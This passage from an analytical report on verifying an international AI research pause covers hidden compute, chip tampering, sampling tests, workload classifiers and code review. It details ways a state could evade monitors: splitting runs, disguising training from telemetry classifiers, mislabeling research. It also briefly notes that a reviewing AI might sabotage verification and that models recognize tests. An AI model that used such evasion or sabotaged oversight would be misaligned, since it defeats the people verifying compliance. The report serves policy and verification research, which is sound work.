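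Their argument against underwater sites is also weaker for research than for training. Most of the experiments in Barnett's list were small enough to run separately, so a failed link would stop only one of them. A single 2 MW capsule, larger than any independently verified one, could hold the medium project. Still, a party has little reason to put a thousand chips under the sea when a building that looks like a supermarket could hold them. An underwater site becomes attractive only at a size that would be conspicuous on land, and the repair problem is worst at that size.

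### Chips spread over many small sites

A party can avoid using large buildings by dividing its chips among many small ones. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) forbade this for training, because it counted chips as one cluster if they worked together over a network. This rule would have been hard to enforce because each site could stay below the registration limit of 16 H100-equivalents, and if inspectors found one, its owner could deny any connection to the others.

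MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a simulation of such a network. The simulation uses published experimental results to predict how well larger networks would train a model over ordinary internet connections. In response to the results, MIRI added a second limit to the draft treaty, so that any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s, would also need to register. Without this limit, a site could use slower chips with plenty of memory and stay under the limit on computing power. MIRI calculates that the change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and require five times as many sites.

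That would mean tens of thousands of sites, with technicians setting up and maintaining each one. MIRI considers it highly unlikely that this could stay secret. A technician might talk, or an inspection at one site might turn up evidence of the others, even if the operators had disguised their network traffic. The initial registration of chips would also leave fewer available for such a network.

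The argument is strong for training a frontier model, but it does not apply to research. The medium project needs only 63 sites of 16 H100s. Each site could run its own experiments and a courier could collect the results, so inspectors would find no network traffic connecting the sites. Owning any one site would also be lawful, so an inspector who found it would need evidence of what it was doing. At this scale the best physical evidence is probably the purchase of a thousand chips, so the verifier would again have to rely on the chip balance.

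### Smuggled chips

Smugglers already move enough chips to equip a covert project. The think tank CNAS (2025) collected press reports of chips reaching China despite American export controls. One smuggler reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s, more than twice as many as the medium project needs. Another arranged a $103 million order, and authorities in Singapore arrested three people on suspicion of diverting servers worth $390 million. Chinese sellers described using shell companies abroad and relabeling shipments as tea or toys.

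Estimates of how many chips have been smuggled into China are uncertain. Epoch AI cites Grunewald and Fist's estimate that smugglers brought in more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s in 2024, and reports that at least tens of thousands of chips followed in 2025. Epoch AI does not think smuggling supplies the millions of chips that China would need to come close to the American companies. But 100,000 chips would roughly equip the large covert project.

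Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese total. Because it calculates world production mainly from manufacturers' revenue, its world total probably still includes these chips, but under the wrong owner. A verifier could therefore detect some of the smuggling by checking whether buyers still have their chips. If a company in a third country bought 2,400 chips and cannot show them to an inspector, the verifier would know they are missing, even without knowing where they went.

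American authorities have also secretly put location trackers in some AI chip shipments that they considered likely to be diverted to China. OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* reported this, citing two people with direct knowledge. The authorities tracked only shipments already under investigation. The Chip Security Act, a bill proposed by US legislators, would go further by requiring exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. This would help with future exports, but it could not recover chips that smugglers delivered before the checks began.

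### Chips made at home

Domestic production creates a different gap in the balance, because a rival cannot see the seller's sales records. According to Epoch AI, Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as China's leading source of AI computing power, at least by the chips' rated speed. The change followed a pause in official Nvidia exports to China. The United States could ask Nvidia how many chips it had sold, but it would have to estimate Huawei's output until inspectors could enter the factories.

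Once an agreement took effect, inspectors could count new chips at the factory. MIRI suggests using cameras and spot checks to compare the number of components at each stage of production and to confirm that the factory destroys its defective parts. Every chip factory produces some defective parts, so a party could divert good chips by reporting them as defective. To use invented numbers, a factory that made a million chips a year and overstated its defect rate by five percentage points could divert 50,000 chips a year, half as many as the large project uses.

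A secret chip factory is less of a concern for now. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that the chips use. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that an advanced chip factory is too large and complex to keep secret today. This could change if less advanced chips were enough for dangerous work. Even then, they expect the factory to be easier to find than the small data centers it supplied.

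### How much could stay hidden

MIRI and the AI Futures Project have both estimated how much computing a well-run search would miss, and their estimates appear to differ widely. A MIRI researcher guesses that the search would miss between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents, but stresses that nobody knows. Some owners might hide chips before the agreement began, and others might collect gaming chips and modify them for AI. MIRI expects the hidden stock to shrink as chips wear out, provided that inspectors prevent new ones from being added.

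The AI Futures Project estimates how much computing China could acquire without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. It assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, and that China's diversion and the United States' execution of the Plan A policies are both competent. It estimates with 80 percent confidence that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing, with a median of about 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

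Most of the difference comes from the size of the world's stock of AI chips. The Plan A scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, ten times the figure Koopmanschap and Barten used.

| Estimate | World stock | Hidden share | Hidden H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 20 million | 0.05% to 2.5% | 10,000 to 500,000 |
| AI Futures Project | 200 million | 0.1% to 1.4% | 200,000 to 2.8 million |
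| AI Futures Project's shares, applied to the smaller stock | 20 million | 0.1% to 1.4% | 20,000 to 280,000 |

If both estimates assume the same world stock of chips, the AI Futures range fits inside MIRI's. This agreement is only modest support for either, since one is an informal guess and the other depends on how well two governments perform. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* says it is a recommendation, not a prediction, and its team had different intuitions about covert projects. The branch of the scenario in which China cheats uses 500,000 H100-equivalents, a third of the median. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, says the search would find 98.5 percent of existing chips. The remaining 1.5 percent is slightly above the top of the AI Futures range.

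The AI Futures figures also describe what China could divert before the verifier starts looking for the covert project itself. Running the chips is riskier than storing them. At one kilowatt each, 1.5 million H100-equivalents would draw 1.5 gigawatts, about ten times as much as the hypothetical underwater cluster. To keep every site below 10 megawatts, the party would need at least 150 sites, each with its own staff and power supply. The number of chips at the top of MIRI's range would require at least 50 sites.

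A covert research project could leave most of that stock switched off. The low end of MIRI's range, 10,000 H100-equivalents, would be enough for ten medium projects drawing 1 MW each. From above, each site could look like a hospital or a supermarket.

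## Checking attested hardware for state tampering

A party that cannot hide enough chips could leave them in a declared data center and falsify their reports. A valid signature does not protect against this if the chip's circuits do not work as the maker claims, or if someone else has a copy of the chip's signing key.

Commercial customers usually deal with this by trusting someone. A bank that rents chips, for example, may distrust the data center's staff but trusts the chip's designer. Baker and colleagues point out that a verifier may have nobody to trust, because a government could direct the designer, the factory, the data center operator and the user to work together against the verifier. Research on hardware security often assumes that only the factory is hostile. The United States and China would both face this problem, since Washington would be reading logs from Huawei's chips and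 Beijing from Nvidia's.

### Where a state could interfere

The earliest opportunity to tamper is during design, when a designer cooperating with the state could add a hidden function, known as a hardware Trojan. *Hardware Trojan Detection using Graph Neural Networks* (2022) lists others who could do the same, including a rogue team inside the company and the outside firms that supply ready-made circuit blocks and design software. It cites a 2012 report of an undocumented backdoor in a military-grade chip that let an attacker extract secret keys. The check available at this stage is to examine the design before manufacture, ideally with formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification. This takes a lot of expert labor and is hard for anything as complex as an AI chip.

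The factory then turns the design into masks, the stencils that print each layer of circuitry. Changing a mask changes every chip printed with it. *EVHA* (2022) describes a system that uses electron-microscope images to find blocks of circuitry the factory added, deleted or altered. Inspectors could also watch the manufacturing. An expert told Baker and colleagues that many people in a company would normally know about a changed mask, because software enforces approvals and tests look for anomalies. A state would therefore need several accomplices, any of whom might reveal the tampering.

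The signing keys are another target. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) treats key theft as the main security problem for chips that report their own location, and it is just as serious a problem for logs. The manufacturer's own key is even more useful, because its holder could issue certificates for devices that no inspector has ever seen. Inspectors would have to make sure that nobody copies keys when the factory creates them. They could also revoke a stolen key, as such systems routinely allow, but only after learning of the theft.

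Firmware is the low-level software that starts and controls a chip. The designer normally signs firmware updates, so a state that controls the designer could get it to sign a version that logs falsely. Baker and colleagues suggest canceling the designer's signing authority and giving it to the verifier. The state would probably want a veto, since a rival that alone approved its firmware could sabotage its chips. The verifier also needs a trustworthy list of the hashes that good firmware should produce. The designer would normally supply this list, but the two sides could instead produce it together by simulating a correct startup. The first piece of firmware to run has to report its own hash, so a malicious version could report the correct one. To rule this out, technicians may have to read the chip's memory under a microscope.

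Chips are also vulnerable to tampering during shipping. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, warns in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that attackers could tamper with hardware before installation, including cables, cooling and power equipment. It mainly worries about China sabotaging Western data centers, but a party might have the same fear about equipment from the verifier. Seals, cameras and spot checks along the route would help. Inspectors could also put glitter glue on each chip and photograph the pattern. They could later use the photograph to confirm that it was the same chip, but not that the chip was free of tampering when they marked it.

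The party keeps the chips in its own building for years after they arrive. Researchers have shown that deployed confidential-computing hardware, which is meant to keep data secret even from a machine's operator, is vulnerable to attackers with physical access. Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in the circuits of a finished chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s, about the number of data center chips of all kinds that Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion. The alternative is to keep monitoring the chips with cameras, sealed enclosures and repeat inspections.

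### A supplier owned by two intelligence agencies

Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines, shows how long a state can keep this kind of interference secret. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly agreed to run the company together, according to DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020). The agencies rigged the machines so they could read customers' messages. More than 120 countries bought them. Customers included Iran, India, Pakistan and the Vatican, according to an account in the Daily Herald. The National Security Archive's *Operation Condor Countries Used Crypto AG Devices* (2020) describes records showing that South American dictatorships used the machines while cooperating against their opponents, unaware that the CIA owned the company.

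The BND used a law firm in Liechtenstein to conceal who owned Crypto AG, even from the company's employees. Iran arrested an innocent Crypto AG salesman for espionage in 1992 and held him for almost a year. The BND sold its share to the CIA in 1993, and the CIA dissolved the company in 2018. Swiss intelligence had known since 1993 that foreign services were behind Crypto AG, but a parliamentary inquiry found that the Swiss government did not learn this until late 2019, as SecurityWeek reported.

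Crypto AG deceived the owners of its machines. Under an AI agreement, the maker and the owner could deceive the verifier together, which is harder to detect because the owner would have no interest in exposing the fraud. Crypto AG's customers had the machines in their own buildings for decades, and most kept using them. Comparing a machine with the maker's design would not have exposed a weakness in the design itself. The Soviet Union and China stayed safe by never buying from the company. A verifier doesn't have that option, because it has to rely on logs from whatever chips the party owns.

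### Comparing chips with their design

To guard against a hostile designer or factory, Baker and colleagues would have the designer disclose the chip's design so that a verifier can check chips against it. Technicians would take randomly chosen chips apart layer by layer and photograph each layer with an electron microscope. The verifier would check that the photographs match the disclosed layout and that the layout matches a higher-level description of the circuit. Experts would separately search that description for hidden functions. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) describes the usual version of this test, in which technicians compare each chip with a "golden" one known to be clean. A verifier that distrusts the designer has no golden chip, so it needs the disclosed design as a reference.

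Chip companies already take chips apart in this way to investigate failures and settle intellectual property disputes. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues doubt that the method would work on the most advanced chips, because these have tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers. Nobody knows how to image all the transistors without destroying the chip, or how to prove that two chips are identical.

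Baker and colleagues are more hopeful. They suggest that technicians could save time by stripping many copies of a chip to different depths at once, and by photographing only the part that holds the key and checks the software. But the verifier would also have to confirm that this part controls the rest of the chip and is not a decoy, so some of the original problem remains. They also list the software for matching a scanned layout to its design as an unsolved problem.

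Disclosure could be as hard to obtain as the technology. Harack and colleagues expect strong resistance from companies such as TSMC and Nvidia and from their home governments, because checking how the chips are made could reveal trade secrets. Baker and colleagues think less secrecy may be lost than it seems, since spies have reportedly already stolen much of the leading designs. Some small security chips have open designs, which outsiders can study much more easily. One laboratory reportedly does 90 percent of its attack testing on open hardware.

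### How many chips to test

Because the test destroys the chip, the verifier can examine only a sample. Suppose a data center has 10,000 chips and the party has altered 100 of them. The verifier would have to test about 295 chips, chosen at random, to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered chip. If only ten chips are altered, it would have to test about 2,590, more than a quarter of the chips in the data center.

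| Altered chips among 10,000 | Tests for a 95% chance of finding one | Tests if each one misses half of alterations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 | 59 |
| 100 | 295 | 590 |
| 16 | 1,710 | 3,410 |
| 10 | 2,590 | 5,180 |

Sampling works well against a medium-sized covert project of 1,000 chips if they are all in one data center. The verifier would need 29 tests, which would destroy less than $1 million of hardware at $30,000 a chip. To find a small project of 16 chips, the verifier would have to destroy about $51 million of hardware. A party could also mix 1,000 altered chips into a million declared ones, and the verifier would then need about 2,990 tests.

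An imperfect test raises these numbers and may make 95 percent impossible to reach. If each test had only a one in ten chance of spotting an alteration, the verifier could test all 10,000 chips and have only a 65 percent chance of finding any of the ten altered ones. The calculation also assumes that misses are random. If the test can't detect a certain kind of alteration at all, more tests of the same kind won't help. Electrical measurements, for example, leave the chip intact, but *Two Countermeasures* puts the smallest Trojans they can detect at about a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the size of the original design. On a chip with 50 billion transistors, a Trojan of a few million might go unnoticed.

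A sample of 295 chips from the data center with 100 altered ones would contain about three altered chips on average. A test that wrongly flagged one normal chip in a hundred would also produce about three false alarms, so the verifier would need a second, independent test before accusing anyone.

The verifier must also choose which chips to inspect, and do so after delivery. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) gives the example of a factory that makes smart cards for bank logins and uses a separate mask to alter only a few chips in a batch. If the factory picked the samples, the inspection would probably miss the altered chips.

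Harack and colleagues add that sampling fails against attacks that need only one altered device, such as getting inside a protected group of chips to read their data. False logging is easier to catch by sampling, because one altered chip can conceal only its own work, so a party that wants to hide more research has to alter more chips. A stolen manufacturer's key is an exception, since one theft could support any number of false identities.

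### Monitors that both sides have vetted

A verifier that can't trust the party's chips could watch them with separate devices. Baker and colleagues propose network taps, which copy some of the data passing between machines, and sensors that measure power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals. Engineers could add many of these to existing data centers. The devices need not be fast, so they could use older, simpler chips. Harack and colleagues say technicians can reliably image single-layer chips with much larger features.

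A tap would work best between individual AI chips, but those links carry terabytes a second, and tapping them would mean redesigning proprietary hardware. Links between servers are easier to tap and carry around 100 gigabytes a second. At that rate a one-terabyte disk fills in ten seconds, so the tap could store only a random sample. Nobody has yet worked out how to use the copied data to show that a cluster ran only the declared job.

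Sensors are simpler but less precise. The verifier would estimate how much power the declared jobs should use and compare that with the sensor readings. In a data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents, a 1 percent error amounts to 1,000 H100-equivalents, the size of the medium project. Baker and colleagues say that external devices are best suited to agreements that can tolerate a fairly small share of undeclared computing, and a ban on research can tolerate much less than a ban on large training runs. Keeping the error small might take one device per chip, or millions in all. One per server rack could be enough if the verifier accepted larger errors.

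Tamper-evident cases would protect the chips and the monitors. These cases show if someone has opened them, and inspectors would check a random sample. Scher and Thiergart describe a stronger version that destroys the chip when it detects tampering. They estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one such system in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Harack and colleagues caution that any protection is very hard to maintain against a state with plenty of time and money.

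In 2025 Baker and colleagues found some of the parts for these countermeasures in use, but no complete system.

| Countermeasure | Available in 2025 | Still research in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing sampled chips with their design | Methods for stripping and photographing chips | Matching a scanned layout to its design |
| Open designs | Open-source security chips | Vetted designs built into leading AI chips |
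| Enclosures | Tamper-evident cameras | Tamper-proof cases for AI servers |
| Network taps | Possibly some suitable devices | Taps between AI chips, and proof that only the declared job ran |
| Sensors | Power meters | Reliable estimates of the power a job should use |

Little money had gone into closing these gaps. Baker and colleagues list only one sizable set of grants for 2024, which totaled $4.1 million and went toward secure processors that would monitor AI chips.

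Shared monitors would also revive an old arms control problem. A state won't want a rival's sealed box in a sensitive building, because the box might be a spying device. But the inspectors can't simply accept a box that the inspected state built, because it might be rigged to give the reading that the state wants. Specialists call the inspectors' half of this problem authentication.

The two superpowers avoided the issue for most of the Cold War. Harack and colleagues say that states checked nuclear weapons agreements entirely with their own satellites and other means until the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. That treaty depended on equipment that let the United States confirm that missiles leaving a particular Soviet facility were permitted. Work on such methods had begun years before the signing. Harack and colleagues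 expect that rival states may also have to design and build AI monitors together.

Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use the same monitoring device, keep it as simple as possible and publish the design. Each side would watch the manufacturing, scan the finished devices and take a random sample apart. The sample size is calculated the same way as for AI chips, but a simple monitor should cost much less to destroy. Limits on what the device could transmit would prevent its use for spying. After installation, inspectors would return to check the seals, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with its tamper-evident cameras.

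The computers that analyze the readings are too complex to vet in this way, so the verifier would supply and guard them. The party would control the room around them and limit what information could leave, perhaps to a pass or fail result. Neither side's protection would then depend on a computer the other had supplied. The verifier would still have to authenticate the monitors, since a false reading from the data center would produce a false result even on a secure computer.

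## Finding prohibited research inside permitted jobs

A party could do restricted research on logged chips without tampering with anything, as long as each job looks like one the agreement permits. It could split an oversized training run into jobs small enough to need no approval. It could present research as product development, safety testing or ordinary science. It could also break a research question into hundreds of routine coding tasks for AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), so that nobody who saw a single task would recognize the question.

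In all these cases the log records the work, but the verifier has to put the pieces together or work out what they were for.

### A large training run in small pieces

A party could divide a run of 10^24 FLOP, the draft treaty's upper limit, into 100 jobs of 10^22 FLOP, each starting from the weights that the previous job produced. No job would need approval, but anyone who added up the compute would see that the total reached the limit.

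People do the same thing with money. American banks must report cash deposits above $10,000, so customers with something to hide sometimes make several smaller deposits, a practice known as structuring. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) compares structuring to the ways a customer might disguise AI work. Banks respond by adding up a customer's deposits over a day. Splitting deposits to avoid the report is itself a crime, even if the customer earned the money lawfully. Banks must also report suspicious patterns. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes one such report from the early 2010s, which led investigators to an international bribery scheme and the seizure of more than $100 million.

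An AI agreement could borrow all of these rules. A ban on dividing runs would be especially useful, because the verifier could act on the division without having to show what the model was for. But a bank usually has little to gain from protecting a dishonest customer, while a state with a covert project may control both the data center and its customers. Deposits are also easier to add up than computing jobs, since ten deposits of $9,000 make $90,000, but a hundred unrelated experiments of 10^22 FLOP don't make one model trained with 10^24 FLOP.

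The verifier therefore needs to know which jobs belong to the same model, and the hashes in the log can help. If the weights at the start of one job have the same hash as the weights at the end of another, the later job continued the earlier one, and the verifier can add up the operations along the whole chain. For this to work, the agreement would have to require every training job to start from random numbers or from weights already in the log. Weights with no recorded origin would then be a violation in themselves. Scher and colleagues also set a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, which is further training of an existing model, so a chain of only ten such jobs would reach it.

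*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes a check that cloud companies could run without reading their customers' code or data. It uses three measurements of each job: total operations, operations per second, and the bandwidth between servers. A job that exceeds the threshold on any of them counts as possible training. The check then combines each customer's possible training jobs if they ran one after another, or if they ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. If their total operations or combined speed is too high, inspectors take a closer look. Seferis and Fist argue that disguising a job would not help much, because a customer can add fake activity but can't remove the operations that training needs.

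Seferis and Fist found that the check could fail if developers learn to train parts of a model in parallel with almost no communication between them. In experiments they cite, researchers cut this communication about 500-fold, but only for models of up to a billion parameters on four servers with eight H100s each. For a frontier model, Seferis and Fist expect the remaining traffic would still be large and regular enough to notice.

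Restricted research is harder to detect, because separate experiments don't need to exchange data. For two thirds of the innovations in Barnett's study, even the combined total for every published experiment is below the draft treaty's monitoring threshold.

The check also depends on cloud companies knowing who their customers are. Scher and Thiergart advise verifiers to assume that a single actor may be coordinating jobs from many customers. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, list work divided among accounts, providers and clusters as an unsolved problem. A cautious verifier could treat a whole country as one customer, but the total would then be of little use, because a country with a million H100s running at 40 percent of their peak performs 10^24 operations every 42 minutes. Following the weights is more reliable because it doesn't require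 knowing who the customers are.

### Rerunning a sample of jobs

Adding up jobs works only if the log describes them correctly. Baker and colleagues would test this by rerunning parts of some jobs on a small cluster that both sides have secured. If the result did not match the one in the log, the entry would be false. Power sensors would have to detect any jobs missing from the log.

Even a small sample is likely to include a false entry over time. Suppose 100 of a party's million daily jobs have false entries. A verifier who reruns a random 1 percent of jobs each day has a 63 percent chance of picking at least one false entry on the first day and a 99.9 percent chance within a week. Rerunning the sampled jobs in full would take about 1 percent as much computing power as the party uses, and rerunning a short stretch of each would take much less.

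Small mismatches can occur without fraud, because chips round their results and may add numbers in a different order each time. The verifier would have to tolerate small differences or require settings that make the results repeatable. A more serious problem, which Baker and colleagues list as unsolved, is detecting code and data designed to pass a partial rerun even though the logged job was not what the party claimed.

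Rerunning is a good check on which code ran, but it gives little evidence of why it ran. If a party labeled a prohibited experiment as safety testing and logged its real code, the rerun would match the log.

### Classifying jobs by power and memory use

A verifier without access to the code can still get evidence of what a job is doing from how the chips behave. Training on a piece of text takes about three times as much computation as running a finished model on it, and the chip must also update the weights. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tried to recognize training from nine readings that Nvidia chips can report every second, including power, temperature and memory use. They collected about 1,400 runs on nine types of chip. Their classifier recognized 98.9 percent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of other work.

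Rahman and Tajdari then went through five rounds of inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to detect them. The classifier caught at least 99.6 percent of disguised training that used several chips, even when it had not been trained on that disguise. It did worst against disguises that the researchers designed after studying how it worked. It caught between 43 and 87 percent of these before it was retrained on them, and all of them afterwards.

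These results assume that the readings are genuine. A party that controls the software could send the verifier readings from a lawful job while running a different one. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) avoided this problem by using a separate sensor, which a verifier could own, clamped around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. The classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy from five seconds of data.

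Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four disguises, which slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. At the largest slowdown, a party would need about three times as many chips to do the same training in the same time. They trained the classifier on three disguises at a time and tested it on the fourth. It caught at least 99 percent of the training in three of the four tests. The hardest disguise mixed brief updates to a small part of the model into long stretches of inference, and the classifier caught 48 to 88 percent of that training. Adding a rule that detects the dip in power during an update raised this to at least 98 percent. All these tests used a single chip. A working system would need the verifier's sensors inside the data center, probably with continuous monitoring on site.

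Scher and Thiergart point out that developers have trained large models at low numerical precision as well as running inference that way, so low precision doesn't rule out training. They were more hopeful about monitoring a chip's memory for changes to the model's weights, and thought engineers could make this work within three years.

Identifying training is enough to enforce a ban on training, but not a ban on research. The draft treaty allows small training runs, and an AI agent designing an experiment uses only inference. Scher expects most realistic definitions of restricted research to be harder to enforce by classifying what chips are doing.

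### When most alarms are false

As in the search for hidden data centers, even an accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose a party runs a million jobs a day, and 100 of them are prohibited. A classifier that catches 90 percent of prohibited jobs and wrongly flags 1 percent of lawful ones would raise about 10,000 alarms a day, and only 90 of them would be real.

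| Check | Prohibited jobs caught | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Rates measured by Rahman and Tajdari | 99 | 30,600 | 0.3% |
| Two independent checks, each catching 90% and wrongly flagging 1% | 81 | 100 | 45% |

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detects training, so its rates apply here only if the prohibited jobs are hidden training runs and none of the lawful jobs is training. In that case, it would catch almost all the prohibited jobs, but it would also flag 30,000 lawful jobs a day for inspectors to check.

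Requiring a second check to agree would greatly reduce the work, but only if their errors are unrelated. In practice, a lawful job unusual enough to set off one check might well set off the other.

Counting alarms by owner also helps. If all 100 prohibited jobs came from one company that ran 1,000 jobs a day, that company would stand out with about 99 alarms, compared with about 10 for a law-abiding company of the same size. But if the party spread the prohibited jobs over a hundred such companies, each would have about 11 alarms and none would stand out. The verifier could instead group alarms by the code, data or weights that the jobs shared, as long as the files were similar enough to match.

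### Reviewing code and AI conversations

Finding research under a false label requires looking at the work itself. Scher proposes that an AI system screen the experiment logs, research documents and all the code at organizations that could do restricted research. The system could report only possible violations, such as a new training algorithm, so that human inspectors would not see trade secrets. Wasil and colleagues would also have inspectors interview developers and audit the records of training runs.

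Code review could reveal that a project is mislabeled. For example, a company might describe a project as a safety study when its code trains 20 versions of a model and ranks them by how quickly they learn. Registering research plans in advance would make such a mismatch easier to spot. Scher thinks registration would mainly prevent accidental violations, but it would also leave a deliberate violator with fewer excuses.

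He questions whether inspectors could be sure that the review happened every time. The log partly addresses this, because inspectors could compare the hash of the reviewed code with the hash of the code that ran. Comparing hashes would not help with his other concerns, which are that the reviewing AI might not be skilled enough, that someone might trick it, or that it might try to sabotage verification.

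The verifier could also inspect what AI agents read and write. Scher suggests running classifiers on all prompts, outputs and uses of outside tools. Many AI companies already screen their own services for prohibited uses, and he expects adding AI research to the list would be fairly easy. Proving to outside inspectors that the screening covers everything would be much harder. Users or the AI systems themselves might also fool the classifier by wording requests to look like permitted work. Since inference needs relatively few chips, the verifier would have to screen virtually every relevant cluster to have much confidence.

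Dividing a question among agents makes this harder still. One agent might speed up a program that loads data, another might write a function to compare two sets of results, and a third might fix an error in a training script. Programmers do all of these things every day. The classifier would miss most of the tasks, but the verifier might still notice an unusual number of alarms across the series. By the estimate used for the small project, 16 H100s could run 160 agents. If each began one task an hour, they would do 3,840 tasks a day. A poor classifier that flagged 5 percent of these tasks and 1 percent of lawful ones would raise 192 alarms a day, compared with about 38 for the same number of lawful tasks. That difference is large enough to justify a closer look, provided the verifier knows the tasks belong together.

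The clearest evidence would be the instructions from the person or AI system that divided up the question. But these might never reach a logged chip if a person planned the work on paper or on a small computer. The verifier would then have to infer the plan from the resulting experiments.

Another option is to let chips run only approved models that can't do restricted research. Scher points out that it is hard to establish what a model can't do, and that the available ways of removing a skill or training a model to refuse are not robust. He compares the idea to digital rights management, the technology publishers use to prevent copying, which has a poor record. Even a successful version might not stop a project that is split into separate tasks, because any model good enough for ordinary programming could do many of them.

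### Whether results give the research away

All these reviews face the objection that reviewers can't determine a program's purpose from its code. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) bases a version of this objection on Rice's theorem, which shows that no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it has a given behavioral property. The paper proposes requiring people to build their programs from a fixed set of controlled operations, so that no one has to analyze arbitrary programs.

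The theorem is a limited obstacle to a verifier because inspectors don't need a method that works for every possible program. They can refuse to approve code they don't understand. The more serious difficulty is that the same program can serve different purposes. An experiment on how training data affects a model might serve a safety study or an effort to build a more capable model, depending on what the researchers do with the results.

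A verifier could reply that research matters mainly when someone uses it, and that a better training method is most valuable in a large training run. Scher therefore proposes checking the code of training runs on monitored clusters for new methods. Inspectors would compare the code with a list of approved methods, probably using software to protect trade secrets. A method not on the list would be evidence of restricted research somewhere, even if nobody had found the original experiments. Inspectors would only have to judge whether the method was new and relevant to frontier AI, which is easier than judging why someone had run an experiment.

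How well this works depends on how many chips the party has hidden. The small project would need five years to complete a 10^24 FLOP run on its own 16 chips, so it would have a strong reason to use a monitored cluster despite the risk of exposure. The medium project could do the same run on its own chips in 29 days. Scher acknowledges that the review can't stop a party from discovering new methods in a secret data center and using them there.

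Successful research would also reduce the project's need for a monitored cluster. After two years of progress at the rate assumed in the draft treaty, the small project could match today's 10^24 FLOP run in less than seven months. A covert project with a few people and 16 chips would probably progress more slowly than the whole field, but its need for a monitored cluster would still shrink as its research continued.

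If inspectors looked only at runs above 10^22 FLOP, a party could test new methods in smaller runs on declared chips. Scher leaves open the possibility of reviewing all training on monitored clusters, which would close this gap but require inspectors to examine far more jobs.

Some advances would not appear in the training code. Better training data can make a model more capable even when every algorithm is on the approved list. Scher suggests logging the data and having inspectors review it, for instance to enforce a limit on text written by AI. Researchers have proposed ways to prove that a model learned from particular data, but he says these are not ready to use. It is also hard to define which improvements in data an agreement should prohibit. Better ways of using a finished model, such as a better method for coordinating several agents, might not need a training run.

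Testing the models is the last chance to notice these advances. If an agreement holds computing power and algorithms fixed, new models should not get much better, so an unexplained gain would suggest that someone had broken a rule. With a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, a model trained with 10^23 FLOP after a year of secret research would perform like one trained with 3 × 10^23 FLOP today. To notice the gain, inspectors would have to distinguish that performance from that of a model trained with 10^23 FLOP today.

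Scher doubts that tests can provide definitive evidence. Researchers can't yet accurately predict a model's capabilities from the resources used to develop it, and models are getting better at recognizing when they are being tested. He would use a surprising score only as a reason to investigate further. The verifier also needs access to the model, so the tests are most useful for models that a developer wants to release. A party that kept its best model secret could submit a weaker one.

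## Research moved to people and small offline machines

The reviews of code, prompts and training runs described so far apply only to work that reaches a logged machine. A developer's staff could discuss ideas in person, write code by hand and run small tests on computers with no network connection. Only the result would then appear in the log.

### Which steps can leave the log

A typical project starts with an idea, which researchers turn into code and test in small experiments. They then analyze the results and, if the idea works, use it in a large training run.

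| Step | What it needs off the log | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | People and a whiteboard | Almost none |
| Code | Ordinary laptops | Loss of the AI systems that now write most code, unless the group runs one offline |
| Small experiments | Up to 16 H100s for many past innovations | Fewer experiments at a time |
| Analysis | Ordinary laptops | Some, without AI help |
| Large run | Thousands of chips | Five years for 10^24 FLOP on 16 H100s |

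Only the large run is really hard to move, and if it takes place on declared chips, inspectors may recognize the new method there.

Coming up with ideas leaves the least evidence of any research step, and it is also where people still contribute most. An employee quoted in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that humans have the ideas and AI models implement and test them about ten times faster than before. But Anthropic argues that breakthroughs come years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, a group would make little progress by talking alone and would need chips somewhere for this repetitive work.

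### What a group loses by working without AI

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how much AI research is now done by AI, though they are self-reported. The company says Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent said they produced about four times as much with Anthropic's best model as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. In August it judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

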